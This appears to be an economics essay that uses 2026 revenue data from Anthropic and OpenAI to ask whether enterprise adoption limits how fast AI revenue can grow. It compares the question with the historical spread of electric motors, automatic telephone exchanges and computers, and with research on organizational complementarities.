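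Zvi thinks Anthropic struggled in the third quarter because many users disliked several of its Opus models, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and Anthropic's Fable model came with data-retention terms that put off some customers. He expected the new Opus 5.5 to restore growth in the fourth quarter, and the October run rate fits his forecast. In September, the share of firms on Ramp paying OpenAI rose 1.1 percentage points, while the share paying Anthropic rose 0.25 points. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company's enterprise revenue grew 32% from June to July.

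Competition can explain a slowdown at Anthropic, but it can explain an industry slowdown only if it also lowers prices. If customers moved $1 billion of spending from Anthropic to OpenAI, total AI labor revenue would stay the same. Whether the industry slowed depends on OpenAI's revenue, and the reported figures of $50 billion and $70 billion are too far apart to tell.

Anthropic may have been short of computing capacity. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. Nolan reports that Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on capacity rented under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its long contracts. A company with idle chips would have little reason to pay that premium. However, some of the new capacity may have gone to training models, and the high price doesn't show that Anthropic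 turned customers away. Cutting prices during a shortage would also be odd, unless the new models needed fewer chips for the same task.

Seasonal spending may explain why Anthropic added less revenue in the third quarter than in the second. Ramp notes that many engineers take holidays in August, and that AI spending has also dipped in November and December. SaaStr objects that the December holidays cut spending by about 20% for two weeks, or about 3% of a quarter's revenue, so an August dip would have to be two and a half times as large to explain the difference. Growth did pick up in October, which fits a seasonal dip. Earlier summers are a poor guide because Anthropic was much smaller then. Its revenue grew 76% in the third quarter of 2025, and growth then slowed in the autumn, when it would have recovered under a seasonal pattern.

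**Customers' budgets.** In spring 2026 some technology companies ranked employees by how many tokens they used. By summer, Roytburg writes, Amazon and Meta had ended such rankings, Microsoft had cancelled subscriptions to Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, and other firms were steering staff to cheaper models by default. Ramp initially reported that spending per employee among its top 1% of firms fell almost 10% in August. The top 1% of spenders provide about 80% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's enterprise revenue, according to Roytburg.

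Later data make the stall less certain. SaaStr reports that the top 1% spent $9,568 per employee in September, up 11.7% from August and 3.1% below July. But SaaStr uses a July figure of $9,873, and Ramp had already revised its July figure to about $8,000. A 3% decline is small compared with such revisions, and later transactions could still turn it into an increase.

These explanations overlap. A firm that switches its staff to a cheaper model does so to save money, but it can switch only because rival developers have made cheaper models good. October's recovery is evidence against a lasting change in demand. The end of summer, new computing capacity and the release of Opus 5.5 on September 22 could each explain the recovery about equally well. SaaStr also cites Opus 5.5, which costs users about 40% less per task than Opus 5, as evidence that price cuts caused the slowdown. But Opus 5.5 was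 on sale for only the last nine days of the quarter, and revenue grew faster after its release.

### What a slowdown caused by adoption would look like

Each of these explanations could be true even if firms were able to take on more AI. If slow adoption were the main cause, several other things should also happen.

| Expected if adoption is the cause | Evidence from July to October 2026 |
|---|---|
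| The volume of AI use levels off even as prices fall | Volume appears to have risen by about 40% in two months at Anthropic |
| Developers have spare computing capacity | Anthropic paid extra for short-term capacity |
| Revenue slows at all developers at once | Unclear, because reports of OpenAI's revenue conflict |
| A better model does little for sales for several months | Anthropic's run rate rose 14% in the month after Opus 5.5 |
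| Established firms stall while young, AI-based firms keep growing | The heaviest spenders dipped, while spending by the median firm rose |

The last row is perhaps the most useful. An insurer with forty-year-old procedures should find it harder to hand work over to AI than a startup that designed its procedures around AI. Startups and technology firms are probably overrepresented among Ramp's heaviest spenders, so if reorganization had been the bottleneck, spending at the median firm should have stalled first. But the median firm's spending may have kept growing only because it is so low. It can go from $11 to $16 per employee by buying a few more subscriptions, without reorganizing anything.

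To settle the matter, developers would have to publish the number of tasks their models complete for each industry and how much of their capacity is idle. If hospitals' use of AI stayed flat for six months while prices halved, models improved and developers had chips to spare, slow adoption would be the most likely explanation. Friar told investors that she would like OpenAI's business customers to pay only for completed work. Revenue from such contracts would measure AI labor more directly than token sales do.

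### Growth from existing customers

Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%. This means that a group of customers who together paid $100 a year ago now pays about $900, even after accounting for those who left or spent less. Established software companies usually consider 120% a good result.

The retention figure supports the view that most growth comes from existing customers spending more. Anthropic's revenue over the twelve months to September 2026 was about 13 times that of the previous twelve months. If the retention figure covers all customers and the same periods, customers from a year ago provided about 9/13, or 70%, of the later period's revenue.

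Some ways of calculating retention can exaggerate how much customers expanded their use. A customer that signed up in September 2025 and spent $10,000 a month from then on would pay $10,000 in the year ending September 2025 and $120,000 in the following year. Comparing the two full years would show retention of 1,200%, although the customer never increased its monthly spending. Anthropic gained many customers in 2025, so this effect could be large if it compares full years.

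The five largest customers provided about 25% of the revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $8.3 billion, and none provided more than 10%. Below them, about 250 customers had spent at least $10 million over twelve months, and more than 1,900 had spent at least $1 million. Financial Express dates the count of 11,900 customers above $100,000 to the end of September. If that is right, the eightfold rise that Big Technology reported took nine months, not six.

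Anthropic seems to be depending less on its top five customers. Sacra, which researches private companies, reports that all other customers provided 79% of third-quarter revenue, so the top five's share fell to about 21%, from about 29% in the first half of the year. Those other customers provided more revenue in the third quarter alone ($13.4 billion) than in the first half ($11.5 billion). If one of the five left, Anthropic would lose perhaps 4 or 5% of its revenue, which is less than it gained in October.

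### How much comes from software and AI firms

Anthropic has not named its five largest customers, and no published figures divide its revenue by industry. Some of it clearly comes from other AI companies. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that, by Anthropic's estimate, customers who broke its terms of service provided 5 to 7% of its 2026 revenue. That would be $1.7 to $2.3 billion over nine months. These customers probably include AI developers who trained their own models on Claude's answers. Those developers were buying training material, so their spending is not AI labor revenue in the ordinary sense.

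Ordinary employers are among the customers. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had each spent at least $100,000 over twelve months, as had more than 30% of the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. But for a company with 50,000 employees, $100,000 is only $2 per employee. These counts show that large firms have completed the purchasing process, but they reveal very little about how much work those firms have handed over to AI.

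Revenue also depends on the kind of work employers pay for. Ordinary employers may be buying software work, as when a supermarket chain buys Claude Code for its programmers. SaaStr reports from the prospectus that users of Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's product for large organizations, cost their employers less than $75 a month on average if they didn't use Claude Code. The top 5% of Claude Code users cost about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500 a month.

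This pattern suggests that software work provides a large part of Anthropic's revenue, possibly most of it. The share could be lower, because software firms also use Anthropic's models to build products that do other kinds of work. For example, payments from a company that sells automated customer service would look like revenue from the software industry, although its product replaces the work of call-center staff.

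### What the growth implies about a speed limit

Any limit that slow enterprise adoption places on revenue growth must be at least as high as the fastest growth that has already occurred. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose 5.6-fold in the six months between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, which is about as long as a short takeoff would last. A limit of threefold growth a year would have allowed only 1.7-fold growth in that time.

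Some of that growth may have come from customers switching from competitors, so the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI is a better test. Together they earned about $17.7 billion in 2025. Their combined run rate in early autumn 2026 was between $121 and $141 billion, depending on which report about OpenAI is right. If their run rate in mid-2025 equaled that year's total, combined revenue grew roughly fivefold a year. This is approximate because the companies' accounting differs, and OpenAI's total includes many consumers who subscribe to ChatGPT. Still, only very large errors would bring the growth down to threefold a year.

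The record does not fit a growth limit on total AI revenue of threefold a year or less, though it might fit a limit of tenfold a year. It also doesn't establish fivefold a year as a maximum, because it can't show how much faster revenue would have grown with more chips or better models.

The evidence is much weaker for work outside software. Suppose 90% of revenue came from software work and grew fivefold in a year. If revenue from all other work grew threefold, the total would grow 4.8-fold; if it grew tenfold, the total would grow 5.5-fold. Reports of OpenAI's revenue differ by $20 billion, so nobody could tell from the totals which case was true. Growth in revenue from hospitals, banks and factories could therefore already be limited to threefold a year without the limit being visible in developers' accounts. The limit would begin to show once AI was doing most of the software work it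 can profitably do, because further growth would then have to come from other work.

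## Why electric motors and automatic telephone exchanges took decades to spread

Economists who expect firms to take years to reorganize around a new technology often cite the electric motor. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian David (1990) used it to explain why computers had not yet made businesses much more productive. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories changed as they adopted electric motors.

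### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In a typical factory of the early 1880s, one steam engine or water wheel drove every machine. It turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these line shafts to shorter shafts and then down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafting turned from morning to night, even if only one machine was in use. When the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop.

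Factories probably first used electric motors in 1883, a year after Edison began selling electric power. At first, owners put a large motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one such motor drove 1,200 looms. It let the mill use power from a dam upriver, but the work inside did not change.

In the 1890s, some manufacturers began to use group drive, in which an electric motor turned a short shaft that powered a group of machines. They could stop one group while the others kept running, and they could put a department where a shaft from a central engine would not easily reach. The Keating Wheel Company, for example, built a factory in 1897 with workshops in six wings at right angles to the main building. Group drive typically used 20 to 25% less coal than steam-driven shafts, but fuel was usually only 0.5 to 3% of production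 costs, so the saving was at most about 1% of those costs.

Much larger gains came from putting a motor on each machine, which engineers called unit drive. Without overhead shafts, manufacturers could arrange machines in the order the work passed through them, and cranes could carry heavy parts anywhere in the building. A broken motor stopped only one machine. In 1901 Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarized reports from manufacturers who often got 20 to 30% more output from the same floor space, machinery and workers. These manufacturers had chosen electric drive and were describing it to fellow enthusiasts, so an average factory might have gained less.

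A few factories had unit drive before 1900, but it became the most common method only in the late 1910s and the 1920s. The table uses Devine's figures for American manufacturing. From 1899 onwards, motor capacity is the electric share multiplied by the total horsepower of factory drive.

| Year | Electric share of drive capacity | Motor capacity, million horsepower | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) |
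|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 0.015 | 127 |
| 1899 | just under 5% | 0.5 | 146 |
| 1909 | 25% | 4.6 | 167 |
| 1919 | 53% | 15.6 | 187 |
| 1929 | 78% | 33.7 | 322 |

Output per hour rose 12% between 1909 and 1919, then 72% between 1919 and 1929. Output per unit of capital also began to rise after 1919, having fallen for forty years. Productivity growth sped up about 36 years after factories first used electric motors, when just over half of drive capacity was electric.

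### Why factory owners waited

Factory owners who switched to electric motors had to pay for a complete new system, even if their steam engines and shafts still worked. David attributes much of the delay to this. Devine likewise found that electric utilities had less success with firms that already generated their own power than with firms building new factories. One shoe factory in Maine still used an electric motor to turn its line shafts in 1962.

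Builders had designed the old factories around drive shafts, with roofs strong enough to carry the shafts and holes in the floors for belts. Electric motors could still help in such a building. The U.S. Government Printing Office, for example, used them to fit in forty more presses without adding floor area. But an owner who wanted a lighter building, with skylights and clear space for cranes, usually had to build a new one.

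In 1891, steam was still cheaper than electricity for plants that needed a lot of power. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, reports that the real price of electricity fell only 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902. It fell 6.8% a year over the next decade and 10% a year from 1912 to 1920, as utilities built larger power stations. In 1909, factories generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity themselves. By 1919, utilities supplied the electricity for 57% of that capacity.

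Expensive power alone can't explain the delay. Driving machinery probably made up closer to 5% of production cost than 10%. If unit drive raised output by 20 to 30%, it would have been worth adopting even if electricity had cost much more.

**Knowledge of the new design.** The idea of a factory without shafts was clear by 1900, but someone had to work out the details for each industry. David's 1990 paper argues that architects and engineers learned to do this only by building many such factories. Toolmakers also had to redesign their products. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their range to unit drive, and an engineer at General Electric still recommended group drive for many uses in 1926. From 1905 Detroit Edison lent motors to manufacturers and did the engineering work for free, because installing a motor did not by itself make customers more productive.

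It is hard to say how much each cause contributed to the delay, because several eased at about the same time. Between 1900 and 1920, power became cheaper, toolmakers redesigned machines and engineers gained experience.

### Disputes about the electricity story

Some economists doubted that the history of electric motors was a good guide to computers. Jack Triplett objected that computer prices had fallen far faster than the price of electricity. David replied by citing Daniel Sichel's estimates that the real price of computer services fell 7.9% a year from 1987 to 1993, compared with 7.0% a year for electricity from 1899 to 1948. Triplett thought Sichel's method understated the fall in computer prices. David answered that increasingly bulky software used up much of the extra speed of newer computers, so users gained less than the hardware figures suggest.

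Others thought that computers had spread faster than electric motors had, and by one measure they were right. The electric share of factory drive took 25 years to rise from about 0.5% to 38%, while the computer share of the services that American businesses got from their equipment made the same rise in 18 years, from 1979 to 1997. David preferred to compare computers with the motors that drove individual tools and machines. Those motors' share of factory power grew 26.2% a year from 1899 to 1914, almost the same rate as the computer share's 26.4%.

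This reply is less convincing than the close match suggests, because the result depends on which motors one counts. David also had to extrapolate the computer share from 1992 to 1997. He warned that such similarities might be coincidences and that nobody could infer the future spread of computers from the history of motors. His more basic answer was that the speed of both changes depended on how hard it was to alter the rest of production, so prices don't settle the question.

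Economists also dispute why productivity rose in the 1920s. Richard Langlois, an economist quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), notes that it grew across many sectors. He thinks the reason might be America's willingness to let new firms and methods displace old ones, rather than electrification or the car. David and Wright, in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, also reject a purely technological explanation. If they are right, the productivity figures are a poor guide to when electrification produced its benefits. The slow spread of motors would still need explaining, because the horsepower figures that show it don't depend on productivity.

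Factory-level data could help settle how much motors contributed, but the original records of the manufacturing census no longer exist. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) therefore uses reports that North Carolina's labor department published on individual factories between 1905 and 1926.

### Automatic telephone exchanges

AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, had advantages over a factory owner: it could raise capital easily, studied automatic switching for years and made its own equipment. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) explain why it still took AT&T almost sixty years to replace the operators who connected calls by plugging wires into switchboards.

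Almon Strowger invented a mechanical telephone switch in 1889. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s but found no worthwhile savings. By 1917 the machines could match operators for speed and accuracy, and AT&T recommended them for large cities, where it expected to need 70 to 80% fewer operators. Its first dial telephones went into service in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Dial service reached 32% of AT&T's telephones by 1930 and 60% by 1940. The last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, closed in June 1978.

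The 89 years between the invention of automatic exchanges and AT&T's last conversion overstate the adoption lag, because for the first 28 years the machines weren't good enough for AT&T's large exchanges. From 1917, AT&T took roughly twenty years to bring dial service to half its telephones and 61 years to convert its last exchange.

Feigenbaum and Gross identified 688 cities that had made their first switch to dial by April 1940, using reports from more than 26,000 newspaper pages and AT&T's list for large cities. They then used census records of individual workers from 1910 to 1940 to compare how telephone employment changed in cities that switched and cities that did not. Their main estimate implies that a switch reduced the number of operators by about 36%, although they describe the fall as nearly 50%. Telephone companies also hired more clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers, and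 each manager oversaw fewer workers.

Switching to automatic telephone exchanges changed other jobs because operators did much more than connect calls. They also timed calls, wrote billing tickets, helped confused callers and handled emergencies. Callers gave the operator an exchange name and a number, but a dial had only digits, so AT&T had to match letters to them. It also had to replace telephones and directories, rewire exchanges and teach the public to dial. Managers at its regional companies doubted the savings, and regulators had to approve new prices.

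Feigenbaum and Gross describe the difficulty with a simple model. Each activity, such as billing, combines its own task with switching, a task that all activities share. An activity costs 1, minus α/2 for each task the firm automates, and minus β if the firm does both tasks the same way (both by hand or both by machine). If α is 0.2 and β is 0.15, an activity costs 0.85 with neither task automated, 0.90 with only switching automated, and 0.65 with both automated. The firm would lose money by automating switching alone, but would gain by automating everything if the savings covered the investment.

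In general, automating the shared task alone makes sense only if α/2 exceeds β. Better machines can therefore remove the obstacle. If α rose to 0.4 in the example, automating that task alone would cut the cost to 0.80, and the firm could start without changing the rest of its business.

The model explains why automation started late better than why it took so long to finish. It finished slowly mainly because towns varied in size. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers, and passes a billion at 45,000 subscribers, so manual switching became very expensive in big cities but stayed manageable in small towns. By 1940, 98% of the fifty largest cities in the sample had at least begun to automate, compared with 7% of those outside the largest 500. The Depression and wartime limits on copper delayed automation further.

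AT&T was a monopoly, so it may have had little reason to hurry. Feigenbaum and Gross reply that regulators tied its profits to its capital, which encouraged it to buy machines. They also note that conversion began in 1912 in both Britain and Australia and took until 1976 and 1991, respectively. But state-owned postal organizations ran the telephones in both countries, so these cases don't show what competing companies would have done.

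### Adoption lags across countries

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries over the past two centuries. Many countries have no reliable record of first use, so the paper infers the starting date from how use grew later. In the model, growth is fast soon after a technology arrives and then slows towards a steady trend, so a country whose use is still rising steeply must have started recently.

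In one study's data, countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, and the lag was shorter for newer technologies. It averaged more than a century for steamships and motor ships but less than twenty years for personal computers. Part of this trend could come from the data ending in 2003, because the longest lag they could show for a technology invented in 1975 was 28 years.

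These lags measure when a technology first reaches a country, not how long firms take to reorganize around it. U.S. factories had electric motors almost as soon as anyone sold electric power, but most factory drive was still mechanical thirty years later. AI models reach most countries over the internet soon after release, so shorter lags between countries are weak evidence of how fast a bank or a hospital can change its procedures.

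### Which causes of delay apply to AI

Old equipment and buildings should delay AI much less than they delayed electric motors. A firm can use an AI model on the computers it already has. Most of the new buildings AI needs are developers' data centers, which limit the supply of AI rather than demand for it.

The price of AI is also falling faster than the price of electricity did. The average price Ramp's customers paid per token fell by about 40% in six months of 2026. The price of electricity fell by only about 10% a year even during its fastest period of decline before 1920.

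Firms may still lack people who know how to redesign work around AI, much as factory owners lacked engineers who understood unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. But an AI model can read a firm's procedures and suggest changes, which neither motors nor telephone exchanges could do. This is the main reason to doubt that AI must take as long to spread.

The connections between tasks would remain, because they come from how firms work. If a hospital used AI to decide how soon each patient should be seen, for example, it would also have to change how it books appointments, schedules nurses and handles complaints, just as AT&T had to change its billing and directories. Feigenbaum and Gross contrast such connected tasks with ones that a firm can automate separately, such as checking card payments for fraud. They also mention hybrid corn, which required no dramatic changes in farming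 and spread quickly wherever it suited local conditions.

If this distinction holds for AI, revenue should come quickly from self-contained tasks and slowly from tasks that affect everything else. Programming may be largely self-contained, since a developer can often test code before anyone else depends on it. That would help explain why software work seems to provide so much of Anthropic's revenue.

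New firms can avoid much of the reorganization, as new factories did. This may be one reason venture-backed businesses on Ramp spend much more on AI per employee than the typical paying firm. New factories had decades to replace old ones, but a takeoff lasting months would give new firms little time to take business from established hospitals and banks.

The speeds of adoption are hard to compare because the data measure different things. The electric share measures how much of the work had moved to motors, while the Census Bureau counts a firm as soon as it uses AI for anything. On a logistic curve, the rise in the electric share from about 5% in 1899 to 78% in 1929 implies that going from 10% to 90% takes 31 years. The Census Bureau's recent figures imply about nine years for firms' use of AI, but this doesn't show that firms are reorganizing three times as fast as factories did.

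### Suppliers' sales before productivity rose

Manufacturers bought many electric motors long before their own productivity rose much. Motor capacity in factories grew about thirtyfold between 1899 and 1919, while output per hour rose only 28%. Devine reports that the output of electrical equipment makers grew around 10% a year over the first quarter of the century, or about elevenfold, while manufacturing output as a whole grew about 4% a year between 1899 and 1919. Utilities also did well, since factory motor capacity running on their power grew about fivefold between 1909 and 1919.

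Factory owners could use electric motors without redesigning their factories. They could replace a steam engine, save some coal or run one department at night. Similarly, a firm can pay for AI to draft letters without changing who approves them.

Reorganizing factories later increased motor sales further. With unit drive, each motor had to handle its machine's heaviest load, whereas a shared motor only had to meet its group's average load. The same machines therefore often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity. Factories added about 18 million horsepower of motors in the 1920s, compared with 11 million in the 1910s.

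These figures are only a rough guide to revenue, because they measure horsepower and output rather than dollars. Electrical equipment also included lamps and other products unrelated to factory drive. Even so, the figures are evidence that suppliers can grow quickly before their customers reorganize.

Electric motors and automatic telephone exchanges both spread more slowly than AI developers' reported revenue has grown. Factory motor capacity grew about 40% a year in the 1890s, when it was still very small, and about 25% a year in the following decade. The combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI recently grew roughly 400% in a year.

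## Computers and the changes that firms had to make around them

Old buildings and high prices helped delay electric motors, but they were hardly obstacles for computers. Firms could put computers in the offices they already had. *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that computer prices fell by more than 17% a year between 1975 and 1996. If old buildings and high prices had been the main causes of delay, firms should have become more productive soon after buying computers.

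In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the New York Times, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists still call this Solow's productivity paradox. Output per hour in American business grew about 1.5% a year between 1973 and 1995, roughly half the rate of the previous quarter century.

Part of the explanation was that firms still had few computers. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel estimated that computers made up about 2% of American businesses' capital in the early 1990s, too little to raise national productivity much even if every machine was worth its price. But the sector that made computers already accounted for a third of the growth in total factor productivity in the 1980s, while producing less than 3% of private output, according to Issues in Science and Technology. Total factor productivity growth is the growth in output that economists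 can't attribute to more labor or capital.

Productivity growth then rose to about 3% a year between 1995 and 2004. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, attributed about two-thirds of the initial speed-up to making and using computers. That largely resolved the paradox, although growth slowed again after 2004. But national figures can't explain why firms took so long to benefit. The usual explanation is that computers raised productivity only once firms had also changed how they worked.

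### Why firms that change one thing at a time stay where they are

Two changes are complements when each is worth more if the other is also made. Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, give a general mathematical definition that also covers choices a firm can't make by halves, such as whether to abolish a department. For two yes-or-no choices it is simple. Let π(a, r) be a firm's profit, where a is 1 if the firm uses AI and r is 1 if it reorganizes its work. AI and reorganization are complements if

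π(1,1) − π(0,1) ≥ π(1,0) − π(0,0)

The left side is what AI adds to profit in a reorganized firm, and the right side is what it adds in an unchanged one. Moving the middle terms across gives the same condition for reorganization, so if reorganizing makes AI more valuable, AI also makes reorganizing more valuable.

Suppose an insurer is thinking of using AI to handle claims. The table shows the change in its annual profit in millions of dollars.

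| | Work unchanged | Work reorganized |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0 | −1 |
| With AI | −1 | +6 |

If the insurer buys AI but keeps its approval process, it loses $1 million, because every claim still waits for the same four approvals and the AI is an extra expense. If it removes three of the approvals without buying AI, it also loses $1 million, because its clerks make mistakes that nobody catches. If it does both, it gains $6 million. AI therefore adds $7 million to profit in the reorganized firm and reduces profit by $1 million in the unchanged one.

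An insurer that tries the changes one at a time will keep neither. It might test AI in one office for six months, correctly find that it loses money, and cancel the contract. Another insurer might try the new approval process, lose money too, and return to the old one. Neither would learn that the two changes together are worth $6 million. Milgrom and Roberts point out that even a firm that plans to make every change may have to make them in steps, and may abandon the plan when the first steps make things worse. They used this to explain why companies outside Japan often got disappointing results when they copied single practices from Japanese firms.

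A firm that knew all the figures in the table would accept a year's loss to reach the $6 million, but firms seldom know which reorganization will work. If AI combined with the wrong reorganization loses $2 million, going ahead is profitable on average only if the firm has more than a one in four chance of choosing the right one.

As with AT&T's switching machines, better technology can remove the obstacle. If better models added $2 million wherever the insurer used AI, AI alone would earn $1 million, and reorganizing would then add another $7 million. Many firms could therefore wait for years and then adopt AI at about the same time. A takeoff could quickly make models good enough to be profitable without reorganization, but firms would still have to work out how to reorganize.

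### The move from mainframes to networked computers

Working out how to reorganize is a kind of invention. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996), in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, call it co-invention, meaning the experiments and discoveries by which users make a technology valuable in their own business. *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* treats the link between suppliers' inventions and users' inventions as a defining feature of technologies such as steam engines and computers.

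Bresnahan and Greenstein studied what happened when large organizations could replace their mainframes. A mainframe was a central computer that ran nearly all of an organization's important programs, and staff used it through simple terminals. From the late 1980s, firms could replace it with personal computers connected to smaller central machines called servers. The personal computers handled tasks such as data entry, and the servers kept the records. The new systems were expected to be cheaper and much easier to use, and sales by mainframe makers fell sharply.

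The study followed 12,545 sites that had a mainframe in 1989, close to 60% of all such sites in the United States. By the end of 1994, 60% of these had installed at least some hardware that could work as a server (42% by a stricter definition), but only 15% had removed their last mainframe. About a fifth of the sites left the survey, so the true shares may be somewhat higher.

Sites where engineers and scientists did most of the computing, including those in oil and gas, chemicals and electrical equipment, moved to servers first. Banks, insurers and state and local governments started and finished late. The expected wait before a first server differed by more than 25% between scientific sites and sites that ran either standard business software or their own complex software.

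Organizations with complicated systems were slower to move from mainframes to servers because they had the most to change. The trade press had expected them to move sooner, since they complained most about their mainframes and so seemed to have the most to gain. An engineer who simulates airflow mainly needs fast calculation and can move the program without affecting many colleagues. But a bank's cash machine network determines what its tellers do, what its managers see and when its customers can get money. Moving it to servers could mean redefining jobs and even changing relationships with customers and suppliers. Organizations often ran old and new systems side by side for months, and paid for both, until they trusted the new one.

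Cheaper hardware made little difference to this decision. Hardware had historically made up only a fifth to a quarter of a typical data center's budget, so even free servers would have cut a bank's data center costs by at most about a quarter. The bank would still have had to rewrite its programs, and programmers who knew the new systems were scarce and expensive.

Bresnahan and Greenstein also tested two popular explanations for the delay. The first was that IBM and other suppliers had locked customers in with software that ran only on the supplier's machines. Sites with close ties to their mainframe supplier did start later, but there was only very weak evidence that they finished later. The second was that computer departments resisted change to protect their own position. If so, sites that had written much of their own software should have been slow both to start and to finish, because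 their computer departments had the most to protect. Among sites with complex systems, those that had written much of their own software did start later, but they removed their last mainframe no later than the others did.

The evidence that co-invention slowed adoption is indirect, because the study inferred the cost of co-invention from each site's industry and the software it ran in 1989. Banks may also have waited because a failure would have cost them more than it would have cost an engineering firm, even if the new system took no more work to design. Complex sites would move last under either explanation, and both could apply to AI.

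Computer makers could improve their products faster than users could reorganize, partly because suppliers can reuse their inventions. A chip maker can sell the same design tens of millions of times, while an insurer's new claims process may suit only that insurer. Firms that adopted computers late could also learn little from those that adopted early. An oil company's experience with running simulations on servers was of limited use to a bank. The same may be true of AI, since programmers adopted it early and their methods may not help a hospital much.

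Server makers could grow quickly while most banks waited. Most of the growth in server capacity came from sites that already had servers, particularly in 1993 and 1994. Mainframe capacity also kept growing, though more slowly, because many organizations built new applications on servers and kept the old ones on mainframes.

### Did computers pay more in reorganized firms?

In *Computing Productivity* (2003), Brynjolfsson and Hitt followed 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. Over one year, firms that added computers increased their output by about as much as the computers cost, as they would with an ordinary investment. Over five to seven years, the gain was up to five times as large. Brynjolfsson and Hitt concluded that firms had made other changes in the meantime, such as introducing new processes and training. Some of the difference could come from errors in the computer data, which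 distort one-year changes more than seven-year changes.

For *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (2002), Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt surveyed large American firms in 1995 and 1996 about how much employees decided for themselves, how much they worked in teams and how skilled they were. They matched about 300 of the firms to records of their computers and output going back to 1987. Firms with more computers tended to have more decentralized work and better-educated staff, and computers added more to output in firms with these traits.

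*Beyond the Productivity Paradox*, an earlier article by Brynjolfsson and Hitt (1998), reports that firms with both heavy computer investment and decentralized work were about 5% more productive than firms with neither. Firms that invested in computers without changing how they worked could be worse off than if they had done neither, as in the insurer's table.

A 5% difference is substantial for a large firm, but these comparisons have weaknesses. The survey measured firms' organization only once, after the period covered by the output data, so the results depend on that organization having changed little in between. It also covered only some features of how a firm works. *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, a review of empirical research on complementarity, recommends studying many features together because a few selected ones describe an organization poorly.

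### Which firms adopt generative AI first

Some uses of generative AI have needed the kind of work that Bresnahan and Greenstein described. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci 2026) gives the example of KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that bought an AI assistant from the software company SAP. KPMG connected the assistant to records of its past software projects, including 200,000 pages of internal documentation. SAP also sells the assistant to KPMG's competitors, but they can't buy those records. Much of the work was deciding which of three million documents to give the assistant. Coding errors reportedly fell by half, and consultants said they saved around ninety minutes a day.

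The most detailed evidence on large organizations comes from OpenAI's customers. In *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues linked accounts for ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organizations, to the finances of American public companies. All of the researchers worked for OpenAI, as employees or paid contractors.

Public companies that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise were much larger than those that didn't. In 2024 the median adopter had revenue of $2.3 billion and 2,934 employees, compared with $210 million and 424 employees for the median non-adopter. Companies in the top 5% of their industry by revenue were also 11 percentage points more likely to adopt. The true difference may be larger, because the study included only a random sample of adopters to protect OpenAI's commercial secrets.

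Adopters had also invested more in intangible capital, meaning lasting assets without physical form, such as staff training and well-designed processes. The study estimated each company's stock of this capital in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, from its past spending on administration, sales, research and software. Adoption was most strongly linked to the stock built from administrative and sales spending, which includes much of what companies spend on building up their organization. Companies with twice as much of that stock per employee were 1.4 percentage points more likely to be adopters. When technology and research-intensive industries were excluded, the link was half as strong and no longer statistically significant.

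The study shows that organizations' use of ChatGPT Enterprise grew quickly after they adopted it. Between June 2025 and March 2026, the number of tokens it produced rose about sevenfold in total and almost fourfold at organizations that had adopted it by June 2025, so these existing customers provided about half of the increase. At that pace, existing customers' use would grow about sixfold in a year. The study can't show which companies use AI at all, because those without ChatGPT Enterprise may have bought Claude or Microsoft's Copilot instead.

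Use accelerated in early 2026 at organizations that had adopted AI at very different times, which is some evidence against the view that reorganization limits how fast use grows. If each firm had needed a year or two to reorganize before using AI heavily, the acceleration should have come earlier at firms that adopted earlier. Better models or new features are a more likely explanation. But much of this use probably needed no reorganization, because the most common tasks were writing, communication and summarizing information.

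**Remote work.** If complements matter, firms that changed how they worked for another reason should find AI easier to adopt. Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, tested this with the pandemic shift to remote work, using a nearly complete collection of American online job ads. Remote work led firms to put documents and processes online and to hire more technical and managerial staff.

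Firms that offered more remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 were also more likely to mention generative AI in their later job ads, but a firm might do both because it likes new technology. Schubert therefore looked at remote work that firms offered because of competition for workers. A firm whose jobs could be done from home faced more pressure to allow remote work if it hired in cities where many other employers' jobs could also be done from home. This pressure depended on where the firm had been hiring in 2019, not on its later interest in AI.

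A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of remote jobs due to this pressure raised the share of job ads mentioning generative AI by 0.4 percentage points. The effect was 0.7 points across occupations within the same firm. Both effects are large compared with the average firm's share of ads mentioning generative AI, which was only about 0.1%.

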